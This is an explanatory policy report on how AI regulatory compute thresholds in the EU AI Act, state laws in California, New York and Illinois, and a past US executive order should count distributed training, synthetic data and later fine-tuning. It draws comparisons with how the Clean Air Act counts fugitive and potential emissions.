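# Whether distributed computing, scraped data and open-weight models should count toward AI regulatory thresholds

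## What are AI thresholds, and which inputs are hard to count?

An AI threshold is a number in a law or government order that determines which developers have certain duties. Developers above the number must, for example, notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents, which developers below it mostly don't have to do. The number is usually an amount of computation, meaning the arithmetic that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted thresholds of this kind, and a United States executive order used one between 2023 and 2025.

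A threshold works only if people can agree on what total to compare with it. That is easy when one company trains one model in one building from start to finish. It gets harder when the work runs in several data centres, when volunteers lend their own machines, when part of the training text came from another model, or when somebody downloads a finished model and trains it further. How much of this a law counts affects who has duties under it. United States air-pollution law has long had a similar problem. A plant's owner faces stricter rules above a certain tonnage of emissions, but some emissions escape without passing through a chimney, and others are only what the plant could emit at full capacity.

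### Training compute

A model like the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, chips repeatedly run the model on examples (mostly text), compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

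Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare total compute, measured in FLOP, to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a different quantity, though people often confuse the two. A slow cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a month.

Converting compute thresholds into chip time and money gives a rough idea of who is likely to reach them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can plausibly sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that rate, one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 32,000 chips would need about three months. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumed a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which he called optimistic. At that price, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $125 million, excluding salaries and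 the experiments that precede the final run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $12.5 million, and one of 10^23 FLOP about $125,000.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers mainly care about capability, since a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it behaves in ways its developer didn't expect. But capability is hard to write into a statute, because scores on a particular test go out of date and a developer can lower a score without making the model less able. Compute serves as a stand-in because researchers have found that models get predictably better as developers train larger ones on more data, a pattern described by scaling laws. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training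 examples, so a single threshold can replace separate ones for model size and data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model when using the same methods. Heim sees this as an advantage because avoiding the threshold this way also removes some of the risk.

A developer can estimate total training compute from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and has a strong commercial reason to do so when the run costs millions. Early estimates matter because some precautions, such as guarding the weights against theft, are only useful if they are in place during the run. The EU's notification duty relies on such estimates. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it.

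Thresholds are also meant to spare small developers. Training cost rises roughly in proportion to compute, so a high threshold covers only wealthy organisations, while a low one can also cover smaller developers. Few universities could afford a $125 million training run, but a well-funded laboratory or a small start-up could afford one costing $125,000. The Commission changed its lowest threshold after a public consultation because its examples of models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic and non-profit researchers, and it judged those models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

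The main weakness of compute as a proxy is that training methods keep improving. Developers can reach a given capability with less computation than before, so a fixed threshold misses models that its drafters meant to cover. Falling chip prices cause the opposite error. Smaller developers can now afford training runs that once only the largest companies could, so the same threshold begins to cover developers its drafters meant to spare. Heim thought in 2024 that chip prices were falling more slowly than training methods were improving. The two errors don't cancel out, because the models wrongly missed are small and efficient, while those wrongly covered are large but dated.

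Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model is for. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech. Although it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model, it does not count as one.

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should act as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a verdict on how dangerous a model is. That seems right, and it affects how precisely anyone needs to count. A rough total is enough if crossing the threshold only opens an inquiry, but if it brings duties automatically, a disputed 20% of the total can determine whether those duties apply.

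### The thresholds on the books

Two compute thresholds apply under the EU AI Act. The Commission treats a model as "general-purpose", and so subject to basic documentation and copyright duties, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind providers, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The higher threshold is in Article 51 of the Act, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider of such a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it poses at Union level, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

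California, New York and Illinois use a higher figure and nearly identical wording. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The statute defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat that definition. All three laws add a revenue test for the heaviest duties.

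| Threshold | Compute figure | Revenue or cost test | Date of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model (Commission's indicative criterion) | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus ability to generate language, or images or video from text | None | 2 August 2025; Commission can fine from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic-risk model | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | None | 2 August 2025; Commission can fine from 2 August 2026 |
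| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | For "large" developers: over $500 million in gross revenue the previous year, affiliates included | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
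| US Executive Order 14110 (history) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |

Models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The revenue test in the state laws sorts frontier model developers into two groups, but does not affect whether a model counts as a frontier model. In California, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A developer with more revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's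 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the law's most notable departure from the common state template.

Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) describes the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025, which applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on compute. (By the rough sum above, that is about the price of a single run at 10^26.) An amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that it replaced the compute-based test with the $500 million revenue figure. New York therefore no longer has to decide which computing bills count toward a developer's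 total, and companies already add up their revenue every year for other reasons.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was the first working example of a compute threshold. Companies had to tell the federal government about training runs, including planned ones, above its thresholds and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The order also had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters, based on their speed. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations, though one appeared to have passed the lower threshold for biological models. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office.

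The EU thresholds allow exceptions, while the American ones are part of the legal definition. In the EU, 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption. A provider above it can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The 10^23 criterion also allows exceptions in both directions. In the three states, a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is outside the law however capable it is. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Until the definitions change, exactly what counts toward the total matters more under the American laws than under the European one.

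The choice of unit also affects what counts. The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while Article 51 mentions only floating-point ones. Most training today uses floating-point numbers, so the difference has little effect yet. Read literally, though, the EU's wording would exclude training in integer arithmetic. Heim recommended that the EU use the word "operations" to avoid tying the threshold to one number format.

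### Four ways an input can spread out

A diffuse input is one spread across places, owners, sources or time, so no single record shows its total. Each kind of spread makes the input hard to count in a different way.

In distributed training, a company might train one model across data centres in three states, with the sites exchanging updates as they go. Each site logs only its own chips and hours, but the company owns all the logs and can add them up. Distributed training is therefore easiest to count when it is spread across locations but not across owners.

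Training inputs are hard to count when they are split among several owners. In decentralised training, several hundred volunteers might each lend a few chips to train a model together. There may be no one who holds all the logs, and no one who is obviously responsible for the regulatory duties. Inputs can also be split among successive developers, as when one company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, another trains it further, and a third trains the result. Each company knows its own share well but may only be able to guess at the shares before it.

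A developer collects training text from millions of web pages. No threshold in the table is measured in data, so a scraped page adds to the total only through the operations the developer performs in training on it. For a page that a person wrote, those operations are probably all there is to count. But some pages now contain text that a model wrote. The computation that produced this text happened earlier, on someone else's chips, and there is no record of it on the page.

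A developer may train a model in stages over several years. It might do the original training run one year, fine-tune the model the next (a shorter round of training to improve particular skills or behaviour), and use reinforcement learning the year after, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Each round might be well below a threshold that all of them together exceed. The state laws expressly count the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer toward the total.

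Real projects combine these kinds of spread. A volunteer project is spread over places as well as owners, and a series of modifications by different developers is spread over owners as well as time.

### Three choices

Disputes about diffuse inputs tend to run together questions that have separate answers.

A counting rule lists the activities that go into the total. The final training run always counts. Fine-tuning, failed runs and using one model to write training data for another are all debatable, and the EU's cumulative total includes some of them.

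An aggregation rule determines which sites, companies and successive rounds of work count toward one total. The state laws already have such a rule for revenue, since they add the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it. If a developer earns $400 million and a sister company under the same parent earns $200 million, the developer is "large" because their combined revenue is $600 million, even though neither company reaches the $500 million threshold alone. The laws are less explicit about computation, although New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

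A threshold can count the operations that a developer has performed, those it plans to perform, or those its equipment could perform. A capacity rule uses the third measure. California's definition of a frontier developer includes intended use as well as actual use, since it covers a person who has started training and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. New York's definition has the same words, but Illinois's leaves them out.

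A hypothetical project shows how much each choice can matter by itself. A company called Alder rents a cluster for 100 days to train a language model. The run finishes on day 50, after using 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Before the run, Alder used another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate practice problems for the new model with one of its older models. After Alder releases the weights, an unrelated company called Birch downloads them and trains the model further, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

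Alder's computation is the same in every case below, but the total depends on what the law counts. The narrowest rule counts only Alder's training run, which used 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is far above the EU's threshold but below the three states' threshold of 10^26. Each of three changes to this rule, made separately, would put the figure above 10^26. If the practice problems also count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If Birch's work is added to the training run instead, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and someone then has to decide which of the two companies owes the duties. If the law instead measures what the rented cluster could have done in its 100 days, the figure is 1.6 × 10^26.

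Under California's wording, the answer depends instead on what Alder intended. If Alder had meant to use all 100 days when it began training, it could have counted as a frontier developer from the first day. It is unclear whether it would still count after stopping at 8 × 10^25, because the same statute defines a frontier model by the computation that went into it. If Alder had always planned a 50-day run and rented the extra days only in case something broke, the idle half of the lease would add nothing in California, but it would decide the case under a capacity rule.

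## How does air-pollution law count scattered and possible emissions?

The US Clean Air Act sets its strictest permit requirements for "major" sources of pollution, meaning plants that emit, or could emit, at least a set number of tons a year. To apply that test, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide whether to count dust that blows off a stockpile, pollution that a plant could emit but probably won't, and emissions from a sister company's plant next door. Companies and environmental groups have challenged its decisions since the 1970s.

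### What a major source has to do

New Source Review is a set of programmes that require owners to get permits to build or expand large plants. The programme that matters most here, Prevention of Significant Deterioration, applies where the air already meets national standards. The federal rule, eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, sets the threshold at 100 US tons a year of a single regulated pollutant for 26 named kinds of plant, such as oil refineries, cement plants and steel mills, and at 250 tons for all others. (A US ton is about 907 kilograms.) Where the air doesn't meet the standards, a separate programme generally uses 100 tons for every kind of plant, and less in the most polluted areas.

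An owner needs a permit before starting to build a new major plant. To get one, the owner must install the best available control technology, which the permitting authority sets case by case, based on how far the plant could cut its emissions given the cost and energy involved. The owner must also model the plant's effect on the surrounding air, usually with a year of measurements, and show that it won't cause a breach of national limits. The public can comment before the authority decides. Smaller plants may need a permit too, but states run those programmes, and EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2022) describes the federal requirements for them as less prescriptive.

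A plant that is major for one pollutant must also control others, at much lower amounts. If a new plant could emit 250 tons of carbon monoxide, its owner must also control nitrogen oxides at 40 tons or more and lead at 0.6 tons or more. Owners therefore have a strong reason to keep potential emissions below 250 tons. *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2011) explains the benefits of avoiding a permit.

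### Emissions that miss the chimney

Fugitive emissions are those that could not reasonably pass through a chimney, vent or similar opening. EPA's examples include dust blowing off surface mines and vapour leaking from pipes at refineries. Dust from a machine is not fugitive if the owner could reasonably have put a hood and duct over the machine, even if they didn't.

Whether fugitive emissions count toward the threshold depends on the kind of plant. The permitting authority identifies the plant's main activity and checks it against a list in the rule. If the plant is listed, the authority adds any fugitive emissions it can quantify to those from the chimneys; otherwise, it generally leaves them out. The list contains the 26 kinds of plant that face the 100-ton threshold, plus any other kind that EPA was regulating under two other sections of the Act as of 7 August 1980.

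Suppose a plant emits 240 tons of a pollutant a year from its chimneys and another 60 tons from open stockpiles. If the plant is unlisted, only the 240 tons count, so it avoids the major-source permit even though it emits 300 tons. If it falls under the catch-all, all 300 tons count and it is a major source. If it is one of the 26 named kinds, its chimney emissions alone are well over 100 tons, so the stockpiles don't affect the result. When an unlisted plant contains a listed unit, such as a large boiler, EPA counts the fugitive emissions from that unit but not from the rest of the site.

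EPA's 1978 rules counted quantifiable fugitive emissions, such as dust, from every kind of plant. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington held that EPA had to identify, through a rulemaking, which sources must count them. EPA issued its list in 1980. The Clean Air Act's definition of a major source, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7602*, includes fugitive emissions only "as determined by rule by the Administrator". A plant's fugitive emissions therefore stay out of its total until EPA decides, after public comment, that plants of its kind must include them.

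The default applies only to the threshold. The court agreed with EPA that once a plant is major, the permit duties cover its fugitive emissions too. If the unlisted plant above had emitted 260 tons from its chimneys instead of 240, its owner would have had to include the 60 fugitive tons when choosing controls and modelling air quality.

EPA has changed its position on whether plants that are already major must count fugitive emissions when working out if an expansion needs a major permit. From 1989 it held that all of them should. The mining company Newmont objected, and in 2008 EPA limited the requirement to listed plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned against that change, and EPA suspended the new rule in September 2009, after about eight months in force. In 2022 it proposed to repeal the rule. EPA's page *Proposed Reconsideration of Fugitive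 Emissions Rule*, last updated in October 2025, still describes the repeal as a proposal, and the text of the rule in July 2026 still includes a suspended paragraph. The pre-2008 rules therefore still apply, along with a 1980 exemption that conflicts with them and that EPA twice forgot to delete. The dispute doesn't affect the test for new plants.

### What a plant could emit

A plant can also count as a major source because of pollution it could emit but never has. Its potential to emit is the most it could emit under its physical and operational design, so the calculation starts by assuming that every machine runs at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year. The owner can subtract the effect of a filter or a limit on hours only if a regulator can enforce it, so an owner who merely expects to run a machine two days a week must still count all seven.

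Suppose an unlisted site's only source of pollution is an engine that emits 50 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. The table shows how limiting the engine's operating hours changes the result.

| Enforceable limit on running time | Metric tons a year | US tons a year | Major at 250 US tons? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (8,760 hours) | 438 | 483 | Yes |
| 5,000 hours | 250 | 276 | Yes |
| 4,000 hours | 200 | 220 | No |

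An owner who accepts the 4,000-hour limit has a "synthetic minor" source, meaning one that is minor only because of a legal cap. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains how this works for data centres, many of which use turbines and engines for power. Backup engines are well suited to a cap because they rarely run, though their potential emissions are large on paper. Even with the cap, the site's 220 tons exceed the Act's 100-ton threshold for operating permits, which are separate from construction permits.

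Reclassifying a pollution source can exempt it from review without a cap on its emissions. The law firm Clark Hill reports that EPA has suggested that combustion turbines, which some data centres use for temporary power, could count as nonroad engines, a type of mobile source. If EPA adopted a rule confirming this, those turbines would be exempt from New Source Review however much they emitted.

Without some penalty for lifting a cap, an owner could accept one, build the plant cheaply and then ask for the cap to be removed. So if a plant becomes major only because a regulator relaxes its limit, the rule requires the owner to meet the major-source requirements as though construction had not yet begun. The engine's owner could raise the limit from 4,000 hours to 4,500 (about 248 US tons) without triggering those requirements. At 5,000 hours, the owner would need the full permit for an engine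 that was already running.

Air-pollution law also has a useful rule about missing records, but it covers only one kind of cap. The owner of an existing major plant can agree to a ten-year limit on the whole site's emissions of a pollutant, and in return can change equipment under that limit without a major permit. Unless the permit gives another method, an owner whose monitoring of a unit stops for a time must report the most that the unit could have emitted during the gap, ignoring any operating limits, and so can't use the missing data to claim that the unit was idle.

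The courts have twice narrowed EPA's definition of potential emissions. Under its 1978 rules, EPA calculated these emissions as though a plant had no pollution controls. In *Alabama Power*, the court held that EPA had to account for the control equipment in a plant's design. EPA then accepted controls and limits only if the federal government could enforce them. In *National Mining Association v. EPA* (1995), a case about hazardous pollutants, the same court found that EPA hadn't justified ignoring effective state and local limits, and sent the rule back to the agency. Later that year it set aside the federal-only requirement in the New Source Review rules. EPA has since accepted limits that a state or local agency can enforce in practice, although the definition in the eCFR still included the words "federally enforceable" in July 2026.

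EPA's recent work on New Source Review has mostly not changed how emissions are counted. *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*, a proposal from May 2026, would let owners build non-emitting parts of a site before they have a permit. Its summary mentions no change to potential to emit. EPA (2024) proposed requiring owners to make emission cuts enforceable if they subtract them at the first step of assessing an expansion, but EPA withdrew it in July 2025, citing insufficient justification and unnecessary burden.

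### Where one plant ends

If owners could decide what counts as a plant, they could easily avoid a per-plant threshold. The rule therefore treats separate activities as one plant when they belong to the same industrial group (their standard industry codes share the first two digits), are on the same property or on adjoining or nearby ones, and are run by the same person or by people under common control.

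If one company runs two food factories on adjoining plots, each emitting 150 tons, they count as a single 300-ton source. They would count as two minor sources if the company sold one to an unrelated business or had built it 50 miles away. They would also count separately if the second factory made furniture, which has a different industry code, even though the total pollution nearby would be the same. A company can therefore avoid aggregation by failing any one of the three conditions.

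EPA adopted the present test in 1980, after the court in *Alabama Power* told the agency that it could combine activities only as far as the Act's words for a source ("building, structure, facility, or installation") would allow. The requirement that sites be near each other has been hard to apply to oil and gas, where one operator's equipment may be scattered over a wide area. The rule now treats two oil and gas sites as adjacent if they are within a quarter mile of each other and share equipment, such as a storage tank.

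If a new factory causes an off-site supplier to expand, the supplier's extra emissions are called "secondary". Like fugitive emissions, they don't count toward the potential to emit that is compared with the threshold. If the factory is a major source, its owner must still include both kinds when modelling the effect on local air.

The rule is weaker at adding up growth over time. Suppose an unlisted plant emits 200 tons and its owner adds equipment that emits another 200. The plant wasn't major before, and the addition isn't major by itself, so the owner needs no major-source permit even though the plant now emits 400 tons. Only the next expansion would face the stricter test. An owner who planned both stages from the start might still need the permit. According to the National Law Review, EPA's collected guidance for data-centre developers includes documents on when several projects must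 count as one.

### Hazardous pollutants

EPA regulates some pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, under a separate part of the Act because small amounts can cause serious harm. The thresholds there are much lower, at 10 tons a year of one hazardous pollutant or 25 tons of several combined, and more emissions count toward them. In *National Mining*, the court upheld EPA's decision to count fugitive emissions from every kind of plant, not just those on a list. It also let EPA add together all emissions from a contiguous site under common control, even if the operations there have different industry codes. The food factory and the furniture factory next door would therefore count as one source for hazardous pollutants but two for a construction permit.

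EPA and Congress have also disagreed about whether a plant can leave the major category. Under a 2020 rule, a plant can leave by reducing both its actual and its potential emissions below the threshold. Under a 2024 rule, certain sources of pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things had to keep meeting the major-source standards even after they reclassified (EPA, 2025). Congress repealed the 2024 rule in June 2025, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources* records that EPA reinstated the 2020 rule on 2 January 2026. Sources of these pollutants no longer have to meet the major-source standards once they reclassify.

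### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with AI thresholds is this report's, not EPA's. EPA's Clean Air Act page for data centres concerns the engines and turbines that power them. The comparison is useful for deciding how to write a counting rule, but it is a poor guide to what an AI rule should count, because a ton of soot and a training operation are different kinds of thing.

It makes sense to add up everything a company emits on a site because the pollution itself does the harm, and two neighbouring plants that emit 125 tons each put about as much into the local air as one that emits 250. Training computation doesn't itself harm anyone, and two models that each took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train aren't equivalent to one that took 10^26, because each is weaker. For AI, the sum therefore means something only when the operations went into the same model. Tons don't fully determine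 the harm from pollution, since 250 tons will harm more people in a city than in a desert, which is one reason why owners have to model the air around the plant.

A ton of soot is also emitted only once, by one plant, whereas a model's training computation can be counted in any number of later totals, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Suppose a company releases a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and 1,000 people each train their own copy further with 10^21 FLOP. Together they have performed about 8.1 × 10^25 operations. If each modified model's total includes the original training, the 1,000 totals add up to about 8 × 10^28, nearly 1,000 times as much. Counting the original training each time may be reasonable, because every modified model has the abilities that training gave it. But the total no longer shows who did the work. Someone who added about a thousandth of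 one percent could end up with the duties of a frontier developer, so a rule that counts inherited computation has to settle separately who is responsible. The same problem arises when a hundred developers use a dataset that one model generated. Air law mostly avoids it because whoever controls a plant also controls what the plant emits.

Air law counts sites together only if they are close to each other, because their pollution mixes in the same air, but data centres hundreds of miles apart can train a single model. An AI law that copied the distance test would miss distributed training, although the common-control test could still be useful. Air thresholds are also annual, so a plant that emits 200 tons every year never reaches 250, while a model's training total only grows. The weakness over successive expansions would therefore be worse in an AI law that counted each round of training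 separately, which the state AI laws avoid doing for a developer's own later work.

The potential-to-emit test suits AI only in part. An engine pollutes whatever its owner uses it for, but a computing cluster might spend the year forecasting the weather or answering customers' questions. A cluster's full capacity is therefore weaker evidence of training than an engine's is of pollution, which is a reason not to copy the air rule directly into an AI capacity rule. Air law's treatment of caps suits AI better. If a developer avoids a duty by promising to stay small, the promise should be enforceable, and a developer that later breaks or renegotiates it should face the duties it avoided.

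The most useful idea to borrow is probably the separation between what counts toward the threshold and what the duties cover. An AI law could leave the computation used to generate synthetic data out of the total, because outsiders can't check it, and still require every developer above the threshold to report it. This would spare small developers a difficult calculation. But some developers, like the 240-ton plant, would stay below the threshold only because of what the law left out.

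The definition of fugitive emissions suggests how to limit that drawback. Emissions are fugitive only if they couldn't reasonably go through a chimney, whether or not the owner built one. By the same reasoning, an AI law should exclude an input only if a developer couldn't reasonably have recorded it. A company that could have logged the work of its own chips but chose not to should still have to count that work. Following the rule for monitoring gaps, it could assume that the chips ran at full capacity. It would be unfair to require the same for scraped text or an earlier developer's training run, because the company was never in a position to keep those records.

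A list of exceptions also needs regular revision. The catch-all for fugitive emissions still covers only industries that EPA was regulating on 7 August 1980, so an industry it began to regulate in 1990 isn't covered unless it is one of the 26 named kinds. Heavy industry changes slowly enough for such an old list to remain workable, but AI training methods change within months, so a list of exempt inputs could be out of date before the first developer had to use it.

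## Which computation counts toward a model's total?

When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, it made little difference whether they counted computation beyond pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. Pre-training then used 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Developers now use far more compute on other steps. For its R1-Zero model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training the base model. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data (text that another model writes) took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, but an extra 25% is enough to push a model already near a threshold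 over it.

Article 51 of the Act sets its threshold for "cumulative" computation but doesn't define "cumulative". A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, includes computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

### What the Commission counts

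The European Commission added detail in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. It thought training methods were too varied and changed too quickly for a complete list, so it gave a general rule with examples. Under this rule, a provider should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updated the model's parameters.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? | Commission's reason |
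| --- | --- | --- |
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes | Contributes to capabilities |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the best |
| Training weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes | None stated |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | May be impossible to tell from other public data |
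| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail | No | Help the model only through what people learn |
| Training a teacher model | No | None stated |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None stated |
| Recomputing intermediate results | No | Only saves memory |

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. A reward model supplies the scores in reinforcement learning.

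Each training step has a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out the corrections. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and calculate them again, which is called recomputation.

The exclusions for teacher and reward models cover the computation used to train them, not to run them. Running a teacher model to generate practice problems is synthetic data generation, so that computation counts unless the data is public. Running a reward model probably counts too under the general rule, because the reward model's scores affect what the new model learns, but the Commission doesn't mention this case.

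All of this applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributed to parameter updates. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP and uses another 4 × 10^22 to generate private training data for it, the cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23. The model is still below the 10^23 threshold, because the computation used to generate the data doesn't count toward it.

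### Where the list came from

Some of the exclusions have a precedent in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2024). The Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers. It left out recomputation because it adds nothing to a model's capability, and discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. Where a product combines several models, the Forum would add their computation together only if the developer had trained them jointly at some point. A chatbot and a separately trained filter that screens its answers would therefore have separate totals. The brief has no rule for synthetic data or teacher models, which were a smaller part of development when the Forum wrote it.

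The Commission's first draft was looser than its final text. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which the Commission's AI Office released in April 2025, counted activities that were part of training or fed directly into it. It left out prototypes, small test runs and other work done before the main pre-training run, as well as anything that improves a model only while people are using it, such as connecting it to other software.

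The draft didn't mention teacher models. A reader could reasonably have concluded that they counted, because a teacher's training contributes indirectly to the student's. The final text explicitly excludes them, so any comparison based on the draft may now be wrong about distillation. The Commission also added the exemption for public synthetic data, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions, cites as an example of what providers can now omit. The draft excluded experiments that came before pre-training, whereas the final text excludes those that helped only by teaching people something, whenever they took place.

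The American state laws are less detailed. Beyond the original training run, they mention only changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning. Generating synthetic data doesn't change the model until the developer trains on it, and training a teacher model doesn't change the student. A regulator could argue that both are part of the computing power used to train the student, but the more natural reading leaves them out. Epoch AI reads the Biden executive order the same way, counting pre-training and post-training (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later training) but not synthetic data generation. The same project can therefore have a larger total under EU rules than under California law.

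### Synthetic data and its rejects

Counting the computation used to generate synthetic data closes a gap. A developer can often get the same improvement by training longer on ordinary text or by generating better text, and if only the longer training counts, it has a reason to generate text instead. The Commission also counts the computation behind rejected samples. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the computation for all 100 counts. This makes sense because the best 10 of 100 samples are usually better than 10 samples used without selection, and the developer had to generate all 100 to get them.

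*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Heim and three co-authors for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a different rule, under which a computation counts only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study's clearest example of such inputs comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through many possible continuations. Training on that move took only about 10^11 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth as much. Counting only parameter updates would therefore have missed nearly all the computation that made the program strong. The study would include the search, because the positions came from the program's own current play and would be much less useful to a different model.

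They would exclude the computation used to generate ordinary synthetic data, such as a file of worked mathematics problems, because any number of models could learn from it. They also want a company that generates data itself to have the same total as one that buys the data. This is fair to the companies but makes the total a poor guide to capability, because a model learns just as much from data that other developers could also use.

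The two tests give different results for a common form of post-training called direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The developer collects prompts, has several models answer them, asks another capable model to grade the answers, sorts the graded answers into pairs and then trains its own model on the pairs. Heim and his co-authors examined the version that the Allen Institute for AI used for its Tülu model. They treated the prompts, answers, grades and pairs as reusable data, so their test excludes the computation used to produce them. The Commission's wording would include the computation used to produce the answers, and probably the grades, unless the data was public.

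Developers object to counting any of this because, in practice, they can't trace the computation to the final training mix. A company might generate data for years, filter it several times, and use parts of it in five different models. It may have records of how long the chips ran but not of which samples it kept. If the data came from outside, it may not even know how long the chips ran. In its draft, the AI Office acknowledged that a provider may be unable to calculate the computation behind a dataset it bought, and may not know how many samples the seller rejected. It proposed to accept reasonable estimates if the provider explained its method. Newer methods make tracing even harder. Kimi K2's developer used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and Epoch AI thinks current rules don't neatly capture the computation behind them.

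The objection is strong for data a company buys but much weaker for data it generates on its own chips. Including rejected samples makes the company's own data easier to count, because it needs only the total time its chips spent generating and doesn't have to trace each sample to the final mix. Counting only the samples it kept would require the record that developers say they lack. Shared data is also difficult to count. If five models are trained on the same private dataset, then under the Commission's general rule each should apparently count all the compute used to generate it, since the data contributed to all five. The annex has no method for dividing that compute between them.

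The line between rejected samples and failed experiments is also hard to draw. If a developer generates a large batch and keeps a tenth of it, the whole batch counts, but if it finds the batch useless and keeps none, the batch is a failed experiment and doesn't count. A developer that produced the data in ten smaller batches and used only the best one could therefore describe the other nine as failed experiments and report a tenth of the computation for the same training data. The Commission would need to check whether the developer planned the batches as separate experiments or as one process of selection.

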